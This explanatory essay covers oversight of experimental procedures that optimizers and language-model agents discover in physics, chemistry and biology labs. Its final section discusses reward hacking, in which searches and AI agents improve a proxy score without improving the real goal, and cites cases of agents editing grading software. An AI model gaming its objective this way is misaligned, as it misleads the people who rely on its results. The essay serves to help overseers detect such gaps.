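# Overseeing Machine-Discovered Experimental Procedures That Humans Cannot Explain

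## How a laboratory comes to use procedures nobody designed

In a self-driving laboratory, robots and software plan, run and analyse experiments with little human involvement. They work in a closed loop, in which software chooses an experiment, machines carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. Chemists, materials scientists and physicists use such loops to make compounds, tune instruments and cool gases of atoms. The loop produces a discovered procedure, a sequence of settings or steps that an algorithm found and no person designed. Some of these procedures beat the ones experts had worked out by hand, and in some cases nobody can say why.

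The people who run the laboratory are still responsible for what it does. They have to set the goal, keep the search away from dangerous settings, check that the improvement is real and decide whether anybody may use the procedure. They usually rely on their understanding of the procedure for much of this. For example, a chemist who knows why a reaction runs hot also knows what will happen if the cooling fails. When a machine discovers the procedure, they may lack that understanding and need other evidence instead.

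The idea of a self-driving laboratory is older than the term. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system that directly controlled laboratory equipment, in 1990. King traces the design of today's self-driving laboratories to Eve, a robot that screened possible drugs and used each batch of results to choose the next batch of tests.

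### One loop, followed through

*Fast machine-learning online optimization of ultra-cold-atom experiments* (Wigley, Everitt and colleagues, 2016) describes an optimization loop small enough to follow step by step. A group at the Australian National University put an algorithm in charge of the last stage of making a Bose-Einstein condensate, a state of matter in which a large number of atoms collect in the same lowest-energy quantum state. The atoms have to be within about a millionth of a degree of absolute zero, often much closer. Physicists first made a condensate in a dilute gas in 1995, and the work won the Nobel Prize in 2001 (Barker and colleagues, 2019, *Applying machine learning optimization methods to the production of a quantum gas*).

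The final cooling happens by evaporation. Two crossed laser beams trap the atoms. As the experimenters lower the laser power, the trap weakens, the most energetic atoms escape, and the rest settle to a lower temperature. The schedule for lowering the power is called the evaporation ramp, and it is usually exponential. Theory supports that shape if atoms collide only in pairs and leave the trap only by evaporation. Real apparatus is more complicated, and Wigley and colleagues thought the exponential ramp was probably not the best one for theirs.

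The algorithm shaped three ramps at once: the current to one laser, the current to the other, and the rotation of an optical plate that dims the second beam. Each ramp had five settings: a starting value, a final value and three corrections that bend the straight line between them. With a total duration shared by all three ramps, there were 16 settings. The search space is every allowed combination of these settings, and covering it in steps of 10 per cent of each setting's range would take 10¹⁶ runs.

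In each loop, the software produced 16 numbers, which the control system converted into ramps and applied to a cloud of about 40 million atoms. The cloud then expanded freely for 30 milliseconds, and a camera recorded how much light the atoms absorbed. The software calculated a single number, the objective, from that picture, and the algorithm tried to lower it.

The team scored each setting with a proxy, a quick measurement that stands in for the quantity people care about. Temperature and atom number were the natural quantities to score, but measuring them accurately close to condensation takes too many runs per setting. The proxy relied on the fact that a condensate has a sharper edge than a warm cloud, which fades out gradually. The software averaged the cloud's optical depth (how strongly it absorbs light) over the parts of the image above the noise and below saturation, and a sharper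 edge gave a lower average. Each setting ran twice. The score was the mean of the two runs, and the estimate of its uncertainty was twice the difference between them. The team reckoned that this estimate is too small 27 per cent of the time, so they put bounds on it. If both runs ended with no atoms, the software entered a fixed bad score.

### How the software picks the next experiment

The scores went into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result of an untried setting and states how uncertain the prediction is. Its working assumption is that similar settings give similar scores. The Canberra software measured similarity like this:

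K(X, X′) = exp[−Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / hⱼ²]

Here X and X′ are two complete lists of settings, xⱼ and x′ⱼ are the j-th setting in each, and Σⱼ sums over all the settings. The correlation length hⱼ is roughly how far someone would have to move the j-th setting before the score changed much. K equals 1 for identical lists and shrinks towards 0 as the lists become more different. The software estimates the correlation lengths from the data as the experiment runs.

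After N trials, the model gives every possible X a predicted score μ(X) and a variance σ²(X). The preprint, Wigley, Everitt and colleagues (2015), sets out both formulas, which in slightly simplified notation are:

μ(X) = β + rᵀR⁻¹(Y − βu)

σ²(X) = s² [1 − rᵀR⁻¹r + (uᵀR⁻¹r − 1)² / (uᵀR⁻¹u)]

Y is the column of N measured scores and u is a column of N ones. The column r holds the similarity K between X and each setting already tried. R is an N-by-N table of the similarities among the tried settings, with the square of each score's uncertainty added along the diagonal. R⁻¹ is the inverse of R, and the raised T turns a column into a row. The variance of the measured scores is s². The baseline β equals uᵀR⁻¹Y / uᵀR⁻¹u, a weighted average of the scores.

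The first formula starts from the baseline and shifts the prediction towards the scores of the tried settings most similar to X. The second gives a variance close to zero near a well-measured setting and slightly more than s² far from any tried setting.

Choosing each next experiment from such predictions and uncertainties is Bayesian optimization. The Canberra rule was to run the X with the smallest value of

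B(X) = b μ(X) − (1 − b) σ(X)

where σ(X) is the square root of the variance and b is a weight that climbs from 0 to 1 over a fixed number of trials and then starts again. (The full version averages μ and σ over several plausible sets of correlation lengths. The 16-setting run used only the likeliest set, to save computing time.) At b = 0 the rule picks the setting about which the model is most uncertain, which Wigley and colleagues compare to acting as a "scientist". At b = 1 it picks the setting with the best predicted score, as an "optimizer" would. A search that only exploits can get stuck on a mediocre ramp, and one that only explores spends its runs mapping bad ones. In tests on synthetic data, sweeping between the two worked better than staying with either, and in the laboratory the team also capped how far any setting could move from the best one so far.

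These formulas don't refer to atoms, lasers or heat, which makes this a black-box optimizer. It improves a score by trying settings, without a model of the underlying physics.

The first 20 trials were training runs chosen by the older Nelder-Mead method, a standard routine that moves step by step towards better scores. The Gaussian process then needed 10 more experiments to converge on a condensate, and the final condensate held 500,000 atoms. Nelder-Mead alone took 145 runs. The paper's abstract calls this a tenfold reduction, but counting the training runs makes it 30 against 145, or about fivefold. The comparison also seems to rest on one optimization by each method, and Nelder-Mead reached condensation every time the team tried it. A fivefold reduction is still useful, and other laboratories have used the software, M-LOOP. *Optimizing loading of cold cesium atoms into a hollow-core fiber*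 (2025) describes a check in which M-LOOP found the same best point as a manual scan of two settings, though such a scan would be impractical with sixteen.

### What each kind of optimizer leaves behind

Whoever must approve a discovered procedure can inspect only what the search saved, and that depends on the kind of search.

Bayesian optimization leaves reviewers a fixed list of settings, a table of every trial with its score, and a model they can query. They can plot the predicted score against any one setting, see where the model is unsure, and read off which settings seem to matter. In a separate run, the Canberra model correctly singled out a setting that the team had not connected to anything. But in the 16-setting run, the correlation lengths settled quickly for the three ramp end points and never converged for the other settings. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry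 and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes Bayesian optimization as the most widely adopted method in self-driving laboratories, so reviewers will see this kind of record most often.

Schlömer and Bohrdt (2025) point out in *Machine learning applications in cold atom quantum simulators* that a neural network can replace the Gaussian process in the same loop. The settings and the table of trials look the same after the change. The network is harder to use because what it has fitted is spread over many weights, none of which corresponds to a single laboratory setting, and it provides uncertainty estimates only if its designers have built that in.

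Reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to train a controller to choose actions from what it observes, may not produce a fixed recipe. Reinschmidt, Fortágh and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in Ultracold Atom Experiments*, trained a network to adjust a cooling laser 25 times in each 1.5-second cycle, in response to live images of the atoms. The result is a policy, a rule for reacting, so the adjustments can differ from one cycle to the next. A reviewer would learn almost nothing from reading the network's weights, so the team tested its behavior by shifting the laser's frequency without reporting the shift to the controller. A controller trained with such shifts corrected for them, while one trained without them replayed a single memorized sequence regardless of the images. The two would have been hard to tell apart under steady conditions.

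Reinforcement learning does not always produce an unusual procedure. In *Efficient Preparation of Fermionic Superfluids in an Optical Dipole Trap*, Min, Li and colleagues (2025) used it and ended up with an ordinary ramp with 20 settings, plus a log of the settings, action and reward at each step.

Agents built on large language models leave the most readable record. *Agent-Based Autonomous Calibration and Control of a Neutral-Atom Quantum Processor* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes one that ran for 90 days on an apparatus in Beijing and logged 877 entries, with fields for the inputs, the analysis, a verdict and the next action. The agent mostly carried out calibrations that experts had already written down, so its log is easier to follow than that of an open-ended search would be. A model has also written laboratory notebook entries at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, according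 to *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026).

A model's readable explanations are easy to trust too much. Isogawa, Okabe and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments*, warn that more reasoning may only lead a model to produce more plausible explanations. Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, a study of an agent that measures quantum devices, note that the models are partly random and that the context they receive influences their conclusions. A written rationale is useful, but a reviewer should treat it as a hypothesis, and a bare table of trials may be better evidence.

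### Three meanings of "cannot explain"

When physicists say they cannot explain a discovered procedure, they may mean quite different things.

Sometimes there is no explanation for why a procedure takes the form it does. In some of the winning Canberra ramps, the control signal rose partway through instead of falling steadily. Wigley and colleagues could not say whether the trap got deeper when this happened, because they had never measured how the controls shaped it. They count skipping that long characterization as a strength of the method, but it also left them unable to explain why the ramps bend where they do.

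Sometimes researchers have an explanation that nobody has tested. The fastest ramp that Min and colleagues found drops quickly but pauses on a series of plateaus. They "expect" the plateaus to help the atoms share out their energy. This is a sensible guess from people who know the system, but they report no experiment that removes the plateaus to test it.

In the mildest case, people understand how a procedure works but not why it uses those exact settings. In *Machine-learning-accelerated Bose-Einstein condensation*, Vendeiro, Ramette and colleagues (2022) tuned up to 55 settings and produced a condensate in 575 milliseconds. A laser technique called Raman cooling does most of the cooling, and a brief evaporation finishes it. It is unclear why those exact values work better than nearby ones, but a physicist who understands the mechanism could be content to leave that open.

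The distinction matters for oversight because people who know a procedure's mechanism have some idea of where it will stop working. An untested guess about the mechanism makes them just as confident on much less evidence, so it is arguably the most dangerous of the three.

### What can go wrong

Four kinds of failure are worth keeping apart, since a check that catches one can miss the others.

The procedure can do harm. Faults in automated work can cause unintended robot motion, spilled materials and damage to the laboratory, according to *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026).

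An autonomous laboratory can produce a false result. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders, reported in a 2023 paper that it had synthesized dozens of new materials within days. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) recounts that the paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

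A true result can also stop being true. Equipment and surroundings change slowly, which physicists call drift, so the best settings one day may be poor a month later. Guo and colleagues needed an agent to recalibrate their apparatus repeatedly because of drift.

Finally, a procedure can have a side effect that nobody notices because nobody scored it. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Copilot for Quantum Sensor* (2025) gives an example from atom cooling. When the optimizer's only objective was low temperature, it found settings that left too few atoms, and when the objective was atom number, the atoms came out hotter. The team caught this trade-off because they measured both quantities. If they had recorded only the score, each search would have looked like a success.

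### How far laboratories had automated by 2026

Optimizing a physics apparatus this way had come to take only an afternoon. *Machine-Learning Optimization and Characterization of a High-Optical-Depth Two-Color Nanofiber Trap* (2026) reports sessions of around 300 measurements each and a total optimization time of four hours. According to Sisson, the larger A-Lab runs through the night at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, and when a rack jams, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it from bed.

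Full autonomy was still rare. Wu and colleagues describe a five-level scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars, and name only a few platforms that have reached level four, where design, execution and analysis need minimal human help. Lee and colleagues call the first generation of autonomous laboratories narrow in scope. Hardware was often the obstacle, because a laboratory can run only the kinds of experiment it was built for. In October 2026, Bai, Zhao and colleagues addressed that limit in *Self-Building Labs*, which describes AI agents that design and configure the laboratory set-up as well as operate it. In their demonstration, the laboratory made quantum dots, which are tiny fluorescent crystals, in 96 wells through 19 robotic stages. Researchers set the goals and approved the plans.

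## What machines have found in physics, materials and chemistry laboratories

The Canberra condensate ramps had a few odd bends, but another team at the same university, working on an earlier stage of cooling, found something much stranger. In *Multiparameter optimisation of a magneto-optical trap using deep learning*, Tranter, Slatyer and colleagues (2018) gave software control of a magneto-optical trap, a device that uses lasers and magnetic fields to collect atoms from a warm vapour. Their trap holds about ten billion rubidium atoms in a cloud 5 centimetres long, at roughly 100 millionths of a degree above absolute zero. They use the cloud for quantum memory, which stores the state of a light pulse in atoms. The memory works better when the cloud has a high optical depth, so they wanted to raise it.

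About twice a second, the trap repeats a cycle in which it collects atoms for half a second, compresses them for 20 milliseconds, spends a millisecond preparing them with the magnetic trap switched off, and then measures them. The search concerned the compression step, which physicists normally do smoothly, raising the magnetic field steadily and shifting the frequency of a second laser, the repump. The repump returns stray atoms to the state that the trapping light acts on. With less repumping, more atoms are in a dark state where the light no longer pushes them apart.

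Tranter and colleagues divided the squeeze into 21 steps of one millisecond. In each step the software could set the frequency of the trapping laser, the frequency of the repump laser and the strength of the magnetic field, for a total of 63 settings. Only the equipment limited these settings, and one step did not have to resemble the next.

The first 126 runs, two for each setting, came from differential evolution, an algorithm that mixes and mutates earlier attempts. Over the next 577 runs, three neural networks learned to predict the score from the settings. Each proposed the settings it predicted would score best, and the apparatus tried all three. Differential evolution supplied every fourth trial so that the networks kept receiving data from other combinations of settings. Each trial took about ten seconds because the trap had to empty and refill before the reading settled. A whole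 search therefore took about two hours, by which time drift was interfering.

The team preferred neural networks because the time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of trials. They did not compare their method with any other, so it is unclear whether the networks were necessary.

### A ramp that jumps between its limits

The winning sequence swings between the highest and lowest values the equipment allows, with little regard for smoothness. It also worked much better than the human one. The best smooth ramps gave an optical depth of 535 ± 8 and the machine's sequence gave 970 ± 20, an increase of 81 ± 3 per cent. (A figure caption in the same paper gives the human value as 530, which makes little difference.)

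These numbers do not come from the score. The score was a quick reading of how much light got through the cloud at a single frequency, with large lenses to stop the cloud from gaming it by bending the beam. For the final comparison the team varied the frequency of the probe light and fitted the whole absorption curve:

I/I₀ = exp[−OD · (γ²/4) / (Δ² + γ²/4)]

I/I₀ is the fraction of light that gets through, OD is the optical depth, Δ is the difference between the probe's frequency and the atoms' resonant frequency, and γ is the decay rate of the excited atoms. (The printed equation lacks the minus sign.) At resonance, Δ is zero and the fraction is e^−OD. With an optical depth in the hundreds, almost no light gets through there, so the useful part of the curve is further from resonance. Images taken from the side also showed a different cloud, denser in the middle and more even along its length,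 with a halo of atoms at the top.

So the gain looks real, but I/I₀ doesn't show what causes it, and the team couldn't explain it either. Tranter and colleagues write that the sequence hints at dynamics "that are not well understood", and speculate that it may resemble release-and-capture effects seen in optical lattices (traps made from standing waves of light). They report no experiment to test this. They also note that a solution at its limits might improve if the limits were wider, which their hardware did not allow.

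Part of the gain may come from the software having more settings to adjust, rather than from a better search. The human ramps were smooth by design, while the software could set each millisecond separately. Nobody would tune 63 independent settings by hand, so the experiment doesn't show how well a person would have done with them.

The team also ran four further optimizations over several days. These settled on different sequences, and the team found many solutions within a few per cent of the best. When they compared the sequences over four months, the ratios between their optical depths stayed constant, even as the best achievable value rose and fell. The differences therefore didn't come from day-to-day changes in laboratory conditions, as the team had suspected. Adjusting settings by hand around each solution only made it worse, so the sequences were separate local optima.

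If several differently shaped sequences perform about equally well, a theory based on the shape of one of them may be explaining an incidental feature. Researchers who want an explanation would do better to look for what the sequences share.

### Cooling procedures that physicists can partly read

Vendeiro and colleagues make a similar point about their condensate work at MIT, where the ramps also rise and fall for no obvious reason. They suggest that a search can settle at random into any of many local optima and produce a complicated waveform. They cite the Canberra trap as a precedent, but they could explain much more about what their own procedure was doing.

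One reason is that the team built the sequence piece by piece. The software controlled the power of two trapping beams and two Raman cooling beams, as well as a magnetic field. Each setting changed linearly within a stage, and the optimizer chose the end points. The team added 100-millisecond stages of Raman cooling one at a time and optimized each one. After five stages the optimizer tended to switch the Raman cooling off, so they added up to six short stages of evaporation. Then they shortened the whole sequence, re-optimized everything together, and repeated this until the condensates were no longer good enough. A typical optimization took several hours and about 1,000 trials, each averaged over five runs.

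That process produced the 575-millisecond condensate, and its final optimization had 42 settings. The 55-setting version, which started without the stage-by-stage tuning, took 650 milliseconds. The small difference suggests that the optimizer needed less human guidance than the team first gave it.

The cooling was also unusually efficient. Physicists track progress towards a condensate by phase-space density, which measures how tightly atoms are packed in both position and momentum. Until the gas was nearly condensed, it rose at a rate of 16 orders of magnitude for every tenfold loss of atoms. The rate was seven for a three-second sequence that the group had optimized extensively by hand. The new condensate was the fastest the team knew of in 2022, but it held only 2,800 atoms. An earlier apparatus produced 40,000 in 850 milliseconds, which is far more condensed atoms per second.

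The team interpreted the result by working out how the trap and the gas changed during the sequence. How fast the atoms can cool depends on the slower of two rates, the rate at which they collide and the rate at which they move around the trap. Early on, the collision rate limited cooling, and the procedure raised the density. Once the collision rate approached the frequency of the trap's slowest vibration, extra collisions mostly caused atoms to be lost, and the cooling beams weakened at about that point. The Raman cooling ended when the gas was too cold for it to work well. Near the end, the trap became almost equally stiff in every direction, which speeds up the sharing of energy.

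The optimizer also improved an earlier stage. At the end of the initial compression, it applied gray molasses, an established form of laser cooling that the group had not been using there. This loaded a similar number of atoms ten times faster than their old method. A physicist can look up gray molasses, so this discovery is much easier to supervise than a sequence of 63 jumps, even though the software found both by optimizing a score.

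Min and colleagues ran a smaller search, over 20 settings, with a more difficult gas, lithium-6. Its atoms are fermions, which cannot share a quantum state as the atoms in an ordinary condensate do. They must pair up to form a superfluid, a fluid that flows without friction. The reinforcement-learning agent had 1,200 runs to shape the evaporation. It explored at random for the first half and improved its policy during the second.

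The learned ramp outperformed the usual exponential ramp by 130 per cent when evaporation lasted half a second, and by 19 per cent when it lasted two seconds. The paper is inconsistent about what improved. Its abstract and discussion give the 130 per cent as a gain in atomic density, which was the agent's reward, while its results section gives both percentages as gains in the fraction of atoms that condensed. Either way, much of the larger figure probably reflects how badly an exponential ramp performs when evaporation is that short. The half-second gas was still hotter than the two-second gas, at no more than 0.38 of the Fermi temperature (the natural temperature scale of such a gas) compared with 0.26.

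The half-second ramp starts by falling more slowly than an exponential, then drops quickly through the plateaus already described. It spends more than half its time removing the last 2 per cent of the laser power. The team connects this slow finish to the superfluid transition, near which a gas takes longer and longer to settle. This effect is well known and fits the timing, but the explanation would be more convincing if the team had shortened the finish and shown that this degraded the superfluid.

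A search sometimes shows which settings matter most. *Machine-Learning Optimization and Characterization of a High-Optical-Depth Two-Color Nanofiber Trap* describes several optimization sessions, each starting from the previous best settings, some of which varied only the fields that had turned out to matter most. This doesn't explain the result, but it leaves physicists with fewer settings to account for.

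### Chemistry loops and the measurements they need

In chemistry, machines often find recipes, which are easier to read than waveforms. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and colleagues, 2020) describes a free-roaming laboratory robot that searched for photocatalysts, materials that use light to release hydrogen from water. The search had ten variables, and a Gaussian process predicted which mixtures to try next. The robot performed 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the starting formulations.

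The search kept the ingredients that helped and dropped the rest. A chemist can learn something from these choices without knowing how the best mixture works. The sixfold gain is less informative than it looks, because it is measured against the robot's starting point rather than the best catalyst an expert could make.

Before the robot started, the team screened 30 candidates and spent about two years setting up the workflow, according to ChemistryViews. Burger, who built and programmed the robot, told Lab Online in *Robot chemist discovers a new catalyst* that the biggest challenge was making the system robust, because each task needed a very low failure rate. The robot worked for 172 of the 192 hours.

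Clio, a closed-loop platform that mixes battery electrolytes, found good ones six times faster than a random search would. *Sustainable Materials Design With Multi‐Modal Artificial Intelligence* reports that the A-Lab, another closed loop, made 36 of its 57 target materials in 17 days. Clio's sixfold gain in search speed is not comparable to the mobile robot's sixfold improvement in its product.

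*Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab* (2025) describes a laboratory that tuned five reaction conditions for different pairs of enzymes and starting materials. The researchers first compared several algorithms in simulated campaigns and chose Bayesian optimization with a Gaussian process, which then needed only a small number of real experiments. The best conditions it found agreed with the existing literature, so the study is a weak example of discovery but a good check on the automated loop. An unfamiliar result is more believable when it comes from a laboratory that has already found known answers by itself.

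The measurements can be harder to automate than the chemistry. *Navigating the path to autonomy* (Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues, 2026) describes building a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory to find solvents in which charged battery molecules last longer. Air ruins the samples, and the best ones take the longest to test because they barely decay. The team's usual method, which detects the charged molecules directly, needed four months of instrument time for 15 combinations. Two other methods identified the decay products but were too slow or needed too much human supervision.

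Robertson and colleagues finally settled on plate readers, kept in a nitrogen-filled glovebox, that track the fading colour of up to 768 samples a week. Even then, some solvents dissolved the plastic plates, and a misaligned robot once picked up a whole plate by mistake. They describe the change as trading information for the ability to measure many samples at once.

I think closed-loop laboratories often find better recipes while collecting less of the evidence that would explain them. A closed loop needs a fast measurement that gives one clear number, and such a measurement usually reveals little about mechanism.

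### A language model's recipe for joining DNA

Unlike the optimizers above, a language model can propose a reason along with a change. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a test of this with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 had to improve molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and put the result into bacteria that copy it. The pieces in this test were a gene for a fluorescent protein and a standard carrier, pUC19.

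Human scientists did the laboratory work. In each of five rounds, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten ways of joining the DNA, the scientists tried them and counted the bacterial colonies, and the best results went into the next prompt. The five rounds covered 44 reactions. Apart from these results, people added only answers to clarifying questions to the fixed prompts. GPT-5 also proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria, in a single round with no feedback.

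The standard joining method works in one tube at one temperature. GPT-5's version begins the same way at 50°C, then adds two proteins at 37°C (gp32, from a virus that infects bacteria, and RecA, from the bacterium *E. coli*), and finishes at 50°C. The best change to the second step was much simpler. The scientists spun the cells to the bottom of the tube, removed half the liquid and mixed the cells again before adding DNA, all at 4°C. Biologists generally avoid such handling because they consider these cells fragile.

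The headline gain was 79-fold, meaning that the same amount of starting DNA yielded 79 times as many clones with the correct sequence as the baseline procedure did. The new joining reaction alone gave a 2.6-fold gain, and the cell handling gave 36-fold. Most of the improvement came from spinning down the cells. The combined gain is closer to the product of the two gains (about 94) than to their sum (about 39), although OpenAI calls the effect "additive".

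Each condition in the first screens was measured only once. When the scientists retested the top eight joining reactions, many showed smaller effects than before, and one from the fifth round held up best. The final figures come from three independent validation experiments on one easy pair of DNA pieces, and OpenAI says the gains are specific to this set-up.

OpenAI proposes that gp32 straightens the loose single strands at the ends of the DNA, RecA then helps each strand find its match, and the second period at 50°C removes both proteins so that the usual enzymes can seal the join. When the scientists tested this by leaving out one protein at a time, either protein alone did worse than the ordinary method, while the two together did better. This is good evidence that the proteins have to work as a pair, but it doesn't establish each step of the proposed mechanism.

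The change in cell handling produced most of the gain, but its explanation is less well tested than the one for the smaller gain. OpenAI suggests that each cell is exposed to more DNA and that removing an inhibitory liquid sharpens the heat shock that lets DNA in. Both ideas are plausible, but OpenAI reports no experiment that separates their effects.

Even people who liked the work had mixed reactions. Miles Wang of OpenAI, who helped run the study, told Axios in *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* that the result was a novel improvement but "not a foundational breakthrough". Nikolai Eroshenko, Red Queen Bio's chief scientist, who also helped run the study, saw "some glimpses of creativity". In *This OpenAI Wet-Lab Blog is Actually Pretty Good*, McCarty (2025) reports that critics online dismissed the result as something a human could have done. McCarty agrees that a human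 could have done it, but defends the study because faster iteration is valuable and a simple, widely used method makes a sensible test. OpenAI does not expect the new joining reaction to replace the standard one for most purposes, because the standard one is simpler and more robust.

### Cheaper protein from a robotic laboratory

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's next biology project, which connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. The task was cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein in a tube from the contents of broken-up cells. GPT-5 designed plates of small reactions, software checked that the robots could make them, and the results went back to GPT-5 for the next round. Over six rounds and six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures.

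The best one made a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, set by a group led by Michael Jewett. The yield rose by 27 per cent, from 2.39 to 3.04 grams per litre.

It is hard to tell how much of this GPT-5 found. Ginkgo's staff changed the stock solutions when early results proved too noisy, and later improved the DNA template and the cell extract. Before the third step (numbered 2), they also gave the model internet access, analysis tools and the Jewett group's preprint. Performance then jumped, and so much had changed at once that nobody can tell how much each change contributed. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Jewett called the final recipe "broadly similar" to the group's own. But GPT-5 had suggested one of the recipe's main savings, replacing expensive building blocks with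 cheaper precursors, before it saw the preprint.

Another difficulty is that a large part of the saving seems to come from amounts that people had set. Cell extract and DNA made up more than 90 per cent of the cost of the record-holding recipe. The robots put fixed amounts of both into every reaction, and those amounts were smaller than in the older recipe: 25 per cent extract by volume instead of 30, and 5 nanomolar DNA instead of 8.7. Based on the published prices and yields, the cost of a litre fell by about $390, and only about $65 of that came from the reagents that GPT-5 was adjusting. Its mixtures still had to give a high yield with less extract and DNA, which is an achievement.

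GPT-5, with human guidance, suggested that extra buffer protects the reaction from changes in acidity and that spermidine, a cheap compound, stabilizes the machinery that makes protein. Smith and colleagues call these explanations plausible but say they need testing in further experiments. In the last round, reactions with spermidine had a median yield of 0.253 grams per litre, against 0.131 without it. Those reactions also differed in other ingredients, so the comparison can't isolate spermidine's effect.

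The recipe did not work for every protein. When the team tried one of the top mixtures on twelve other proteins, six appeared clearly on a standard gel and nine were detectable by another test. Ginkgo Bioworks nevertheless began selling the improved reaction mix, and the explanations for why it works are still hypotheses.

### The cases side by side

The table lists GPT-5's two cloning changes separately because their gains and the evidence for their explanations differ so much. The gains can't be ranked because they are measured against different baselines.

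| Procedure | What the search could vary | Gain and baseline | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeezing a rubidium cloud (2018) | 63 settings | Optical depth up 81%, from 535 to 970, over the best smooth ramps | Speculation, with no test |
| Fast rubidium condensate (2022) | 42 settings for the 575 ms version; 55 for the 650 ms version | Phase-space density up 16 factors of ten per factor of ten in atoms lost, against 7 for a manual sequence | Known cooling methods; the team interpreted many features from the state of the gas |
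| Evaporating lithium-6 (2025) | 20 settings | Up 130% in 0.5 s and 19% in 2 s, over an exponential ramp | Plausible account of each stage, with no test |
| Photocatalyst mixtures (2020) | 10 variables | Six times the activity of the starting formulations | Helpful and harmful ingredients identified |
| Enzyme reactions (2025) | 5 conditions | Optima in line with earlier literature | Agrees with known results |
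| GPT-5's DNA-joining reaction (2025) | Open-ended; 44 reactions tried | 2.6-fold over the standard reaction | Proposed mechanism; tests show that the two proteins work as a pair |
| GPT-5's cell handling (2025) | Open-ended; 13 protocols tried | 36-fold over the standard handling | Plausible account, with no test |
| Cell-free protein synthesis (2026) | Reagents and their amounts; 29,527 mixtures tried | Cost down 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram, against the published record | Hypotheses from correlations |

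## Setting a goal that cannot be met the wrong way

Each of these searches improved a number that people had chosen in advance, and the number was usually a proxy. The optimizer uses only that number, so it can't distinguish a setting that improves only the proxy from one that also improves what people care about. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, defines it as improving a measured objective "by exploiting omissions or artifacts". Both problems occur in laboratories. A score can omit something important, such as how many atoms survive the cooling, or respond to something irrelevant, such as a beam that misses the detector.

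### Why a search finds the gap

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) defines the proxy gap as

g = Ĵ − J

where Ĵ is a procedure's score on the proxy and J is its score on the real goal, in the same units. A search for a high Ĵ therefore favours settings with a high J, but also settings with a high g.

A simple case gives a feeling for the size of the effect. Suppose J and g vary independently across the search space, each following a bell curve, with variances σ_J² and σ_g². If a setting scores s above the average, the part of that lead that comes from the gap is, on average,

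s · σ_g² / (σ_J² + σ_g²)

If the spread of g is half the spread of J, a fifth of the apparent gain is false. This happens even with a decent proxy, because the search selects high scores. The false share can be larger in real searches, since physics limits how good the result can get but may not limit the measurement error.

More optimization can also widen the gap between the proxy and the real task. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study of AI agents that repeatedly rewrote code to improve it. The proxy improved but the real task did not in 26.4 per cent of cases after 10 steps, and in 57.8 per cent after 100. A vacuum chamber probably offers fewer loopholes than a computer, so these percentages don't apply to laboratories, but the trend may. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, concludes that the problem can occur in any system that maximizes an objective. It advises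 distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

An expert who can read a procedure may still catch the problem. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) distinguishes general exploits, such as editing the grading software, from task-specific ones, which a reviewer can recognize only by knowing what legitimate progress looks like. In an ordinary cooling ramp, a step that does nothing for the cooling would stand out. But every step looks strange in the magneto-optical trap's sequence of 63 settings, so a step that only fools the detector would be hard to tell from the rest.

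### How the trap experiment protected its score

The trap's score was the amount of probe light that got through the cloud:

C(X) = (1/P) ∫ p(t) dt

Here p(t) is the detector's signal during the light pulse, and P is a reference reading that corrects for changes in laser power. The software tried to lower C, because a cloud with a higher optical depth absorbs more light. But a dense cloud can also act as a lens. If it bent part of the beam past the detector, the reading would fall even though the atoms had absorbed no extra light. If it focused more light onto the detector, the reading would rise, and a cloud with a high optical depth could score poorly.

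The team scored each cloud with light tuned 90 megahertz below the rubidium atoms' resonance, which has a natural linewidth of about 5.75 megahertz. By the absorption formula given earlier, a cloud with the human ramps' optical depth of 535 should transmit about 58 per cent of that light, and one with the machine's 970 about 37 per cent. A cloud no better than the human ramps produced could therefore have matched the machine's score by bending away a little over a third of the light that got through.

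Tranter and colleagues dealt with this before the search began. They used large lenses to collect the bent light, and they chose a probe frequency far from resonance partly to reduce the bending. They don't report a search without these precautions, so it is unclear whether the optimizer would have found the trick. Before each trial, they also refilled the trap from empty until successive readings varied by less than 2 per cent, so that atoms left over from one sequence would not affect the score of the next.

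The absorption curve they measured afterwards is a good test for lensing because it covers both sides of resonance. Atoms absorb equally at equal distances above and below resonance, whereas a cloud that focuses light on one side of resonance spreads it on the other. Lensing should make the curve lopsided, but the measurements fitted the symmetrical formula well. The light still travelled along the same axis, so the pictures taken from the side are arguably more independent evidence, although they show where the atoms are, not the optical depth.

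### A circuit that depended on its chip

An accurate score can also test too little. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an evolutionary algorithm that configured a programmable chip, a grid of logic cells that software can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, using a 10-by-10 corner of the grid and no clock. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat. The algorithm kept a population of 50 configurations, each 1,800 bits long, and tested every one on the real chip.

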